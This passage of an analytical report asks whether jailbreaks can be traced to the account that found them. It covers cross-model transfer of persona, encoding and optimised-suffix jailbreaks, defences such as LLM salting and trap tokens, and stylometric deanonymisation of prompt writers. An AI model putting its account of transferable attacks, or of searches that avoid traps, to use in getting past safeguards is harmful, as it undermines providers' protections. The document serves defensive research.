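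An encoding may therefore show which kind of model the person who found the jailbreak used. If only the newest models can read a cipher, that person presumably had access to one of them. This is much less help to a provider trying to tell its own accounts apart, because its variants would normally share one underlying model and could decode the same ciphers. For encodings to separate the accounts, the provider would have to train only some variants to refuse encoded requests. If half of the variants refused every ROT13 request and the other half answered, a published ROT13 jailbreak would give the provider one bit of evidence about which account it came from.

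### Making two models more alike

Similarity and transfer could rise together because both depend on something else, such as the training data. To test this, Angell, Brinkmann and He made pairs of models more alike and checked whether more jailbreaks then transferred. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". They trained each student on its teacher's answers to harmless requests and on 5,120 of the student's own refusals. Angell explained that they included the refusals because training on harmless answers alone destroys much of a model's safety training. The teachers never received a harmful request during distillation.

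One pass through the data raised similarity substantially. The largest gain came from distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B, which raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Untreated pairs had rarely scored above 0.5. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one made almost no difference, probably because they were already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

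To measure transfer, the researchers took the set A of prompts whose average score on the student was at least some threshold τ, and then calculated how often those prompts worked on the teacher:

T(τ) = (1/|A|) × Σ (success of prompt x on the teacher), summed over every x in A.

T is the transfer rate between two models, counting only jailbreaks that are strong on the first. Angell and colleagues varied the strength threshold, τ, from 0.5 to 0.9. Distillation raised T in all three model pairs, especially at higher thresholds. Angell described the gains with the 33 ready-made techniques as somewhat marginal, though they were bigger for larger models. When the researchers instead optimised suffixes against the student, transfer rose by almost half in one pair and by more in the largest.

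T can rise in two ways. Jailbreaks that work on the student may work on the teacher more often, because the student has become a better stand-in for it. Or jailbreaks that never worked on the teacher may stop working on the student, and so drop out of the average. The second happened at least once. Before distillation, the amoral-chatbot persona nearly always broke Qwen 2.5 7B but seldom broke its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation, Qwen began refusing it too, so the persona worked on fewer models even though the two had become more alike.

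The experiment supports the idea that shared representations cause transfer, but it is small, covering three pairs of models, one pass of training and one method of optimising attacks. The rise in transfer also did not closely follow the rise in similarity, and Angell said in his talk that the researchers don't really know what the underlying mechanism is.

The experiment suggests a high *t* for safeguard variants, because variants made from a single pretrained model would probably be more similar than most of the pairs in the study. A listener at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would arrange harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but its refusals would be completely different. Angell agreed that such counter-examples are possible, but argued that finding a correlation with harmless prompts is the more impressive result, because those prompts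 seem to have less to do with jailbreaks.

A provider that makes variants by changing only the refusal training would be creating something very like the listener's example. The Qwen case suggests that this could work for particular prompts, since one short round of training made a persona that had nearly always succeeded start to fail. A provider could probably make its variants respond differently to jailbreaks it already knows about. Tracing would require them to respond differently to a jailbreak that nobody has written yet, which would be harder to achieve.

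Jailbreaks often transfer between companies' models, so the person who finds one doesn't need an account with the provider whose model it is used on. Angell mentioned that AI companies have emailed jailbreak researchers to ask what they were doing, and that companies can ban accounts. Someone who works on an open-weight model avoids that risk, and a jailbreak they find may still work on a commercial model.

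### One mechanism or several

Researchers disagree about whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness inside a model. Ball and colleagues think they largely do. For each type of jailbreak, they measured how much adding the jailbreak changed the model's activations, averaged over 282 harmful requests. The average change is that type's "jailbreak vector". The vectors of very different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions. Their average similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

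To test whether the similarity mattered, Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted the vector for a different type of jailbreak from the model's activations while it was answering. The jailbreaks then succeeded much less often, and Qwen1.5 14B consistently went back to refusing. Even a vector made from unreadable optimised suffixes helped against prompts in ordinary English. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had much less effect.

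Ball and colleagues suggest that successful jailbreaks weaken the signal inside the model that marks a request as harmful. That would fit earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing one direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing. But the weakened signal doesn't explain everything. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from their jailbreak vectors, the vectors stayed almost as similar to one another. The jailbreaks that weakened the signal most were also not clearly the most effective.

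Kirch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that different techniques exploit distinct features. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a model's activations at the end of a prompt and predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. For techniques that had appeared in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. They then left one technique at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Accuracy typically averaged under 70% and was often worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The probes had still picked up at least some patterns that affect the model's answers, because using them to adjust the activations nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers.

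Both results could be right, because the experiments tested different things. Subtracting a vector shows that one kind of change can restore refusals, which could be true even if the jailbreaks bypassed them in different ways. The probes test whether successful jailbreaks look the same inside the model across techniques. *Jailbreak steering generalization*, an earlier account of the work by Ball and colleagues, points to a mixture of shared and separate features. It notes that the vectors also cluster by type, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. Angell also thinks some attacks work through different mechanisms.

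The choice of models and techniques may explain part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that are easy to jailbreak, and they left out ROT13 and Base64, the two encodings most likely to need a mechanism of their own. Kirch and colleagues found that their probes generalised best to unfamiliar techniques on the Mistral model, the only one of their five without safety fine-tuning. Jailbreaks may look alike in weakly protected models because almost any of them works, while stronger refusal training may leave only more specialised ones. But Ball and colleagues also got their result on better-protected Llama models, with the two or three jailbreaks that worked there. A June 2026 journal paper listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, links the transfer of optimised suffixes to how strongly they push a model's activations away from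 refusal.

Neither experiment measures transfer between models directly. A jailbreak with a mechanism of its own can still transfer if every model has the same weak spot. The dispute does matter for a provider designing safeguard variants. If all jailbreaks exploit one mechanism, extra refusal training would make a variant stricter against all of them at once. The variants would then differ mainly in strictness, and a jailbreak that got past a strict variant would get past every laxer one. If a jailbreak worked on the tenth strictest of 50 variants but on none of the nine above it, the provider could rule out only those nine as the one the finder used. If the finder had used the strictest variant, the provider couldn't rule out any.

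If jailbreaks work through several mechanisms, the provider could make some variants better at resisting personas and others better at resisting encodings. Different jailbreaks would then get past different groups of variants, and a series of leaks could narrow the search further than if the variants differed only in strictness. Kirch and colleagues found that the best technique differed between models, which suggests that this is at least possible. But their models came from four different developers, and variants of a single model would probably differ much less.

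### Old jailbreaks on new models

Jailbreaks also carry over between successive versions of one company's models. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers who report flaws in AI systems, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs all of them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on the next version, Opus 4.8, and only 11 on the newer Fable 5.

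These are 0DIN's own figures, and the company also sells a scanner for testing models against known attacks. Hall treats the last figure as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before testing finished. He doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains, so the counts can't be converted to success rates. He also doesn't say whether the catalogue grew between the tests or whether the 91 were all among the 130.

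Even so, the counts show that many jailbreaks still work after a change of model. The count fell by only 30% from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. It fell by 88% with the step to Fable 5, though an unknown part of that drop comes from the shortened test. Published techniques are also the easiest to defend against, because developers can train on them directly, so the counts may be a poor guide to how well a new jailbreak would transfer.

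Some of the drop may come from Fable 5's classifiers, which have a wider safety margin, rather than from the model itself. Angell, Brinkmann and He recommend external classifiers of this kind. If jailbreaks transfer because models have similar representations, more refusal training won't remove the underlying weakness. But a developer can build and update a filter independently of the model, and the filter may stop a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals.

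The eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were already in 0DIN's catalogue when the model came out, so ordinary customers can't have discovered them by using it. If one of them had turned up on a forum a week later, Anthropic could have run it on every variant of Fable 5 and learned nothing about who found it.

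## Jailbreaks that depend on one model or one safeguard

Some jailbreaks spread much less easily than persona prompts. They work on one model and fail on closely related ones, and developers have built defences meant to have this effect. The best evidence that models have their own weaknesses comes from Chang and colleagues, whose two pretraining runs supplied one of the worked cases.

### Models that differ only in their pretraining run

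Chance affects both pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which includes refusal training. A number called the seed sets the model's random starting values and the order in which it sees the data, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

Chang and colleagues asked whether two such models would break on the same jailbreaks. They started from 25 data recipes, each a collection of text with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe they took three existing one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets 20 times, and an AI judge recorded which answers were refusals. A model's *vulnerability profile* is the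 list of rates at which it failed to refuse each prompt.

They then correlated the profiles of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means two profiles rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would fall short of 1, so the researchers divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. They estimated each model's reliability by comparing its odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

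They also took the 10% of prompts that broke the first model most often and measured how often those prompts broke the second.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | How often the first model's most effective prompts break the second |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% as often |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% as often |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% as often |

The order of the correlations was the same in all 25 data recipes. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The data mattered more for how often a model broke, accounting for about half of the variation in average rate between models.

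Even these correlations understate how much the models differ. Nearly every model refuses the bluntest requests and gives in to the strongest templates (ready-made wording that a user wraps around a request), so any two profiles look alike. Chang and colleagues could remove this effect for 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests. They estimated the strength of every template and the difficulty of every request, and subtracted both. The gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what distinguishes a model is therefore how it responds to particular combinations of template and request. Someone who posts a template with the request left blank probably discards most of this information.

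The researchers also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting values and the same data in the same order. The new models matched the original, and each other, only slightly better than models from different seeds did (0.844 against 0.814). Graphics processors don't do long calculations exactly the same way each time, and those tiny differences seem to be enough to produce a different set of weaknesses. A provider that deleted an old model could not recreate its weaknesses by repeating the training.

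The gap between runs also appeared in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters and with a second set of safety data. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same answers. But the judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. A non-refusal can also be a useless answer, so not every non-refusal in the profiles is a successful jailbreak.

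The best attack also differed between training runs. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a second model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a new run on the same data.

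Finally, Chang and colleagues used the profiles to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Each of the 75 runs had two models, which had seen their safety examples in different orders. They took one model from each run as a reference and matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With 50 prompts chosen at random, 98% of matches were correct on average. The same method found the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have found two.

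### From a profile to a single text

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that jailbreaks carry no signal about where they came from, but a provider with a forum post faces a different problem. Non-refusal rates can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Chang and colleagues took either a whole unknown row or 50 random cells from it, and looked for the known row that matched best. The provider has only one column, which it can fill in by running the posted text on all its variants. It doesn't have the finder's row, and knows only that the text presumably worked for the finder at least once.

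The amounts of evidence are very different. Picking one run out of 75 takes 6.2 bits of information, and the 50-prompt test used 1,000 answers from the unknown model, 20 for each prompt. A provider could do something similar if a finder published 50 jailbreaks with a record of how often each had worked and failed, but few people keep such a record, and fewer would post it.

One jailbreak gives far less information about the account. Suppose a prompt from the most effective tenth always works on the finder's variant and works on variants from other pretraining runs with probability t = 0.931. One leak then gives log₂(1/t), or about 0.10 bits, and the provider would need 194 leaks to single out one account in a million. If the variants shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety examples, t would be 0.994, and the provider would need about 2,300 leaks.

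The finder's choice of jailbreak could reveal more than its success does. Suppose someone tries all 91 templates many times and posts the one that works best, and the provider then works out which template is best on each of its variants. With p = 0.67 and t = 0.27 from the study, checking whether the posted template matches a variant's best one gives 0.50 bits on average. That is about eight times as much as the earlier test of whether a reliable prompt also works elsewhere. But it depends on a very methodical finder, and a second post of the same winning template would add no information.

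A provider would also struggle to make variants that differ this much. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for one pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model. Fifty such variants would take 750,000 hours, and commercial models are often far larger, so variants of one commercial model would almost certainly share a pretraining run. In the study, models that shared a run were nearly identical, although their safety training also differed only in its order. The researchers say they have not shown that a profile still identifies its run after a different kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

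Pretraining runs differ between companies and between successive generations of models, so the result is more useful for identifying which model somebody tested a batch of jailbreaks on than for telling that model's customers apart.

### Attacks on text and attacks on internal values

Optimised suffixes seem to be better evidence, because a program builds them from the details of one model. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), runs for several hundred steps. At each step, it uses the model's parameters to estimate which replacement tokens would make a compliant answer more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best.

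Gupta and colleagues distinguish *data-space* attacks, which target a model's input, from *representation-space* attacks, which target the values that the model computes from that input. A suffix is text, so it is a data-space attack, and its poor transfer can't be explained by saying that it attacks a model's internal values.

Their mathematical example shows why the difference matters. One model computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ turns the input x into H internal numbers and w combines them into an output. A second model rotates those numbers to get Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation, and combines them with Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, including one with an added suffix.

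Suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal numbers. The first model's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first model, the second model's output is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The change is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large as in the first model, or 1.2% with H = 4,096 internal numbers. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but the example isolates the effect.

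One experiment used *soft prompts* on eight language models. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors, 80 in this case, that goes into the model before the words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on the others, even when the models had the same internal size.

Soft prompts did transfer between related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 versions. Soft prompts found on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. The versions' internal values pointed in almost the same direction, with an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

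Safeguard variants that a provider makes by ordinary fine-tuning would resemble those 13 versions, so even the kind of attack that depends most on a model's internals would probably transfer between them. A soft prompt also couldn't appear as a published jailbreak text, because it is a list of vectors, which a user can't type into a chat window.

### Why suffixes transfer unevenly

A text suffix doesn't necessarily transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes against pairs of models that read both pictures and text, then tested them on 14 others using text alone. The same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Suffixes seemed to work better on models built around the same language model as those they were optimised against.

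Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the cause of transfer. They ran GCG on two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, 100 times for each of 100 harmful questions, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They also used 100 existing suffixes each for Vicuna and Llama 2. They measured how each suffix moved a model's activations relative to the model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts.

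Suffixes generally worked on more questions when they pushed the activations further away from refusal or further sideways, at right angles to the refusal direction. When the researchers considered the factors together, the push away from refusal was the strongest predictor overall. How similar two questions were in meaning did little to predict whether a suffix would carry over from one to the other.

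Very few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, while suffixes from Llama worked better on Qwen. This fits the earlier example in which variants differ only in strictness, and a provider can rule out only the accounts on variants stricter than the finder's.

Researchers can also deliberately make a suffix specific to one model. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) did this in *TRAP* to check whether someone else's application was secretly running a particular model. They asked for a random number and added a suffix optimised to make that model give a number they had chosen in advance. With four-digit numbers, the three models they targeted gave the chosen answer 95.2% to 100% of the time, while other models gave it less than 1% of the time. Suffixes that worked on a seven-billion-parameter model never produced the chosen answer on the 13-billion-parameter model in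 the same family.

To achieve this, they ran the search for 1,500 steps, instead of the 500 in the original GCG work, to overfit the suffix to one model. They also barred tokens that hinted at the number, such as number words in several languages, because those hints could also work on other models. The original GCG work aimed for universal suffixes and optimised them against four models at once. How specific a suffix is to one model therefore depends heavily on how it was made.

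The method of Gubri and colleagues solves the reverse of the provider's problem. The investigator already has the model and writes a prompt to test whether an application uses it. The suffixes in these prompts are not jailbreaks, and the test became unreliable after some changes to an application's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The models tested are also several generations old.

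A more basic obstacle to learning about an account from a suffix is that the customer may be unable to optimise it on their own variant. GCG needs the model's parameters, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Other search methods need only the probabilities that some services return for each token. A customer with neither would have to optimise on an open-weight model and hope that the suffix transfers. Any fine detail in the text would then come from the open-weight model, not the customer's variant.

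### Salting a model

Many companies run the same few language models with little change, so a jailbreak found on one copy may work on all of them. Developers can try to make suffixes less transferable by changing the model. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes one such technique, LLM salting, from the security company Sophos. It is named after password salting, in which a system adds a random value to each password before scrambling it so that attackers can't reuse one precomputed table against every user.

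To salt a model, the developer first finds its refusal direction, then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of ordinary and harmful requests. The usual training objective keeps the model refusing. A second term penalises activations on harmful prompts when they line up with the original refusal direction, so the model learns to refuse in a different way. The penalty applies only to five middle layers, where the original direction was most prominent.

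Vörös tested salting with 300 GCG suffixes per model that had all worked on the original. Salting cut their success rate from 100% to 2.75% on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and to 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of suffixes out of 300, so they may be averages over several runs. On LLaMA-2, ordinary fine-tuning or a changed system prompt lowered the success rate only to roughly 40 to 60%. Both salted models scored about as well as before on a standard test of general knowledge.

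The lowest transfer rate in the worked cases, 2.75%, gave 5.18 bits per leak. At 1.35%, the formula gives 6.21 bits. The rates for ordinary fine-tuning and changed system prompts give 0.74 to 1.32 bits, still much more than a handwritten jailbreak is likely to give.

All these rates describe suffixes that move from an unsalted original to an altered copy. A provider that wanted to trace jailbreaks would give different accounts differently salted copies, and would need to know how often a suffix found on one copy worked on another. Vörös doesn't report that rate, and it may not be as low. A password salt is random and differs for each user, but LLM salting trains every copy with the same penalty against the same direction. Vörös suggests that salting in effect inverts the refusal direction. If so, two salted copies of one model could end up with much the same inverted direction, and a suffix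 made for one might well work on the other.

A provider could perhaps avoid this by choosing a separate target direction for each copy. It would then have to check that every copy still refused reliably and that nobody could easily find a suffix that worked on all of them.

The evidence is also limited because both models date from 2023 and GCG was the only attack tested. Vörös leaves larger models and other attacks to future work. Persona prompts and other jailbreaks in ordinary language might survive salting better, since they don't rely on a string tuned to a model's exact internal values.

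Vörös also found that ordinary fine-tuning left the refusal direction almost unchanged, yet about half of the suffixes stopped working on LLaMA-2. It seems that suffixes can fail after changes that barely affect how a model refuses. For a provider, this makes system prompts the easiest source of variants. They could yield around one bit of information from a suffix optimised against one particular prompt, but probably far less from a role-play jailbreak.

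### Trap tokens

Salting changes which suffixes work but leaves no mark in their text. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the suffix search leave one. They chose 100 "trap" tokens that are rare in normal text, such as a word without the space that usually precedes it, and fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters to change how the model responds to them.

The fine-tuning makes trap tokens count as progress in a program's search for a suffix, while harmful answers stay unlikely. It also trains the model to give a harmless answer without a refusal when a trap token is present, and some programs count any answer without a refusal as success and stop searching. A search should therefore either fail or produce a working suffix that contains trap tokens. To trace a suffix, Du and colleagues calculate the share of trap tokens in the prompt and treat any share above zero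 as a match.

Five search methods, run on three models with 100 harmful requests each, produced 124 suffixes that worked, and 109 of them (87.9%) contained a trap token. But 91 of those 109 came from a single method, whose suffixes all contained one. Of the 33 suffixes from the other four methods, 18 did.

According to the abstract, the defence cut the attack success rate to below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is about 1%. That figure counts only working jailbreaks that contain no trap. If every working jailbreak counts, about 8% of the 1,500 attempts succeeded, compared with 53% on the unprotected models.

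The mark shows that a suffix contains tokens from the trap list, which suggests that somebody optimised it against a protected model. It does not identify the account or the particular model, and Du and colleagues list identifying the source model as future work. False matches are also possible, since at least one in ten samples of ordinary text scored above zero on Vicuna.

In principle, a provider could give each variant its own list of traps. A trap token in a published suffix would then point to a variant, giving up to 5.64 bits if there were fifty variants. Du and colleagues did not test this, but they found that suffixes kept their traps when used on other models, and some worked there. A mark has to stay in the text in this way so that the provider can read it wherever the suffix appears.

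The mark disappears if the attacker knows the whole list of traps. In a test with 25 harmful requests, a search that avoided every trap produced trap-free suffixes, but none of them worked. In the main test, 15 jailbreaks worked without a trap. A pirate decoder fails without its keys, but Du and colleagues don't report whether a trapped suffix fails once its traps are deleted.

The defence is also limited to attacks that search for a suffix step by step. Du and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that work through their meaning, so a manually written role-play prompt would contain trap tokens only by accident.

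### Variants of a classifier

A provider could also make variants by changing its classifiers, which would be much cheaper than pretraining several models. But none of the experiments on pretraining runs, soft prompts, suffixes, salting and trap tokens measures how well jailbreaks transfer between versions of a provider's classifiers. Du and colleagues compare their method with several guard models, but these are separate products, not variants of one.

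The closest figures are in the last row of the worked cases, where jailbreaks got past other defences almost as often as past the one they were aimed at. If separate defences fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, versions of a single classifier may well be even harder to tell apart. Similarly, models that differed only in the order of their safety examples during post-training had almost identical weaknesses. A classifier that a provider deliberately trained on different examples might behave differently. To find out, the provider would have to train several versions, search for jailbreaks against each one separately, and test every successful jailbreak on all the others.

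## Whether the wording identifies the writer

Even if a jailbreak works on every variant, its wording might resemble the way one customer writes. The provider can compare the wording with the many customer prompts in its logs. It doesn't have to plant a mark beforehand, because customers already have their own writing habits.

### Features, profiles and thresholds

Stylometry starts by turning texts into numbers, called features. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for news articles whose features include the number of different words, average word and sentence length, amount of punctuation, a readability score and several others. It also counts function words such as "the" and "is", which people use whatever their subject. Other systems count pairs of words or short runs of letters, or train a neural network to give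 similar numbers to texts by the same person. The analyst combines the features of each person's known texts into a profile, then measures how close the unknown text is to each profile.

With enough text, wording identifies the writer very reliably. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small language models on about 643,000 tokens by each of eight novelists. The model trained on the right author was always the best at predicting a book that none of the models had seen. Function words alone gave reliable patterns for five of the eight novelists, and the remaining words alone did so for six. A jailbreak contains only a tiny fraction of the text used for each novelist.

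In *closed-set* identification, the system ranks a fixed list of candidates and names the closest, so it always gives a name. In the *open-set* case, the writer may not be on the list, so the system also needs a threshold for rejecting a match that isn't close enough. A provider trying to match a forum post to an account faces the open-set case, because the person who found the jailbreak may have used another company's model.

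Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, show how to set such a threshold. They took Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people and measured the distance between pairs. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people 0.371. The threshold that separated the groups best was about 0.265, and a same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair 96% of the time. If both groups were equally spread out, about 7% of the different-author pairs would still fall below the threshold, so a search of a million accounts would wrongly match about 67,000 people who didn't write the text.

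### PromptPrint

Prompts are usually much shorter than reviews. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether prompts still identify their writers, using WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The study kept only the first message of each conversation, because people tend to pick up the model's wording later on. After filtering, 20,680 English prompts remained, 20 from each of 1,034 users. Half of them were under 98 characters, about the length of a sentence.

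The experiment used five different splits of the users. In each split, about 828 users were candidates, each with 16 prompts for the profile, two for tuning and two for the test. The other 206 or so were outsiders for the open-set test.

Patel and colleagues' best system for naming the writer combined two components. The first counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to those that appear in few prompts. The second is a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The system ranked the right user first 64.2% of the time (top-1 accuracy) and among the first five 79.3% of the time. The reported chance rate is 0.097%, or one in 1,034, but the system chose among about 828 users, so chance was slightly higher, at about 0.12%.

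Word counts alone reached 63.0%, the encoder alone 52.4%, and ten general measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, 24.9%. Patel and colleagues conclude that people's choice of words identifies them more than their meaning does. The style measures did poorly because the same person writes differently from one task to the next. Someone may use short commands and many digits to ask for code, then write a factual question differently.

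By Fano's inequality, identifying the user with 64.2% accuracy among 828 candidates requires each prompt to carry at least 5.3 bits of information about its user. Chang and colleagues' rates gave less than a fifteenth of a bit for a jailbreak that depends weakly on its variant. For ordinary prompts, the writer may therefore be a much stronger source of evidence than the variant.

### What changing the wording did

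Patel and colleagues also altered the test prompts and ran the combined system again. Besides top-1 accuracy, the table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true matches at the same rate as it accepts outsiders. The last column shows how often a true match scored higher than an outsider, where guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the test prompts | Top-1 accuracy | Equal error rate | True match scores higher |
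|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.421 | 60.3% |
| Synonyms, at the 30% rate | 64.1% | 0.422 | 60.3% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets, at the 30% rate | 56.4% | 0.423 | 59.6% |
| Paraphrase of the whole prompt | 42.9% | 0.703 | 23.6% |

The synonym result shows less than it seems to, because the test replaced only adjectives and adverbs, and a one-sentence prompt may contain no adjectives.

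After paraphrasing, the open-set test did worse than chance, with an equal error rate of 0.703. Patel and colleagues' scoring method probably contributes to this, because an outsider gets the best score from about 828 comparisons, while a true match is compared only with the user's own profile. If the paraphrase moves the prompt away from that profile, most outsiders will score higher than the true match.

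They write that the fingerprint "vanishes entirely" under paraphrase, but their own figures contradict this. The system still put the right user first 42.9% of the time, roughly 350 times the chance rate, which requires at least 3.2 bits per prompt. The paraphraser was also old, based on PEGASUS, a language model from 2020. A current model would probably change the wording more and preserve the meaning better, so the result is a poor guide to what rewriting does today.

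### What the system may have recognised instead of style

The dataset identifies users only by a scrambled form of their IP address. Everyone in an office may share one address, and one person's address may change from week to week. Patel and colleagues argue that these errors make the task harder, so their accuracy is a lower bound. This is true when unrelated people share an address. But if a program or a team sends hundreds of prompts built on the same template from one address, that address looks like one very consistent writer, which makes the task easier. Patel and colleagues kept the users with the most prompts, which makes such cases more likely, and none of their four filters removes repeated prompts.

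Repeated topics can also be mistaken for style. A user who asks about the same tax software every day repeats the same nouns, and a system that counts words will match them. Three results suggest this is happening. The encoder, which responds mainly to meaning, found the right user more than half the time by itself. Replacing adjectives and adverbs made no difference, and much of the match remained after a paraphrase meant to keep the subject and change the wording.

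Topic can help a provider identify who wrote an ordinary prompt, but it may not help with a jailbreak. The customer's profile may consist of questions about tax software, while the published jailbreak is a story about a chemist.

The candidate list was also short. With word counts alone, accuracy fell from 76.9% among 100 users to 62.3% among all 1,034. If it kept falling by the same amount for every tenfold increase in users, it would be about 19% among a million. That figure is very rough because it extends the trend across three more powers of ten.

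### The open-set case

When Patel and colleagues set the threshold to accept only 0.1% of outsiders' prompts, the combined system accepted 6.1% of true matches. Another of their systems accepted 7.0%, but the results varied too much between the five splits to show which was better.

Suppose the provider builds profiles of 828 people who post jailbreaks on forums, then compares them with one prompt from each of its million accounts. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 innocent accounts would match a profile. Even if all 828 people were customers, only about 50 would match their own profile, so about one match in 21 would be correct.

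Comparing one published jailbreak with a million customer profiles gives much the same result. The 0.1% is the chance that an outsider's prompt matches any of 828 profiles, so the average chance of matching a single profile is at least 1.2 in a million. The provider should therefore expect at least 1.2 innocent accounts to match, while the account of the person who found the jailbreak would match only 6.1% of the time. A match provides at most 15.6 bits of information, but singling out one account in a million takes 19.93 bits.

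Writing style is more useful if the provider has already narrowed the list to about 1,000 accounts by other means. The chance that even one innocent account on that list matches would be only about 0.12%, so a match would be strong evidence. But 94% of the time the finder's account wouldn't match, and the provider would then learn very little.

These figures are uncertain because each split had at most about 4,100 prompts from outsiders, so about four prompts determine the 0.1% threshold.

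### Why jailbreaks are harder than ordinary prompts

All of this assumes that the person who sent a prompt also wrote it, which is often untrue of jailbreaks because people copy and edit each other's templates. If someone takes a 300-word persona prompt and changes 30 words, nine-tenths of the text reflects the habits of earlier writers. A stylometric system may then point to one of them, who could be a customer who had no part in the latest version.

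Copied templates also distort the profiles. Suppose 5,000 customers have pasted the same well-known template into a chat. Their profiles all contain its unusual phrases, and a system that gives more weight to rare words will weight those phrases heavily because few other prompts contain them. A new jailbreak based on that template would then resemble all 5,000 profiles. The provider could remove known templates from the logs first, but it would have to recognise edited versions too.

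Users also ask language models to write or polish jailbreaks for them. The wording then reflects the model's habits more than the user's.

Even a jailbreak that somebody wrote alone may not sound like them. Role-play prompts are often in a character's voice, and a customer's other prompts may be requests for recipes or code. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites earlier research in which signs of authorship did not always carry over between news articles and social media posts. If the finder has an account only for jailbreaks, its profile would be a better match, but its logs probably contain the published text or its drafts, which the provider can find without stylometry.

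A long jailbreak written by one person might be easier to attribute than the prompts PromptPrint studied. Many persona prompts run to several paragraphs, and PromptPrint left out any over 2,000 characters.

Several jailbreaks by the same writer would identify that writer much more reliably than one. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bao and Carpuat in which a system guessed who had written Reddit comments. Its first eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with sixteen. A forum user who has posted sixteen original jailbreaks may be quite recognisable, if nobody else wrote or edited them.

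### Language models that name authors

Newer research uses general-purpose language models to identify writers, and the results are improving quickly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no list of candidates, web access or writing samples to compare, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

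In one test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews' text and authorship had never been public. The model also named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models picked the right author of a scientific text 42% of the time, while human researchers did so 11% of the time.

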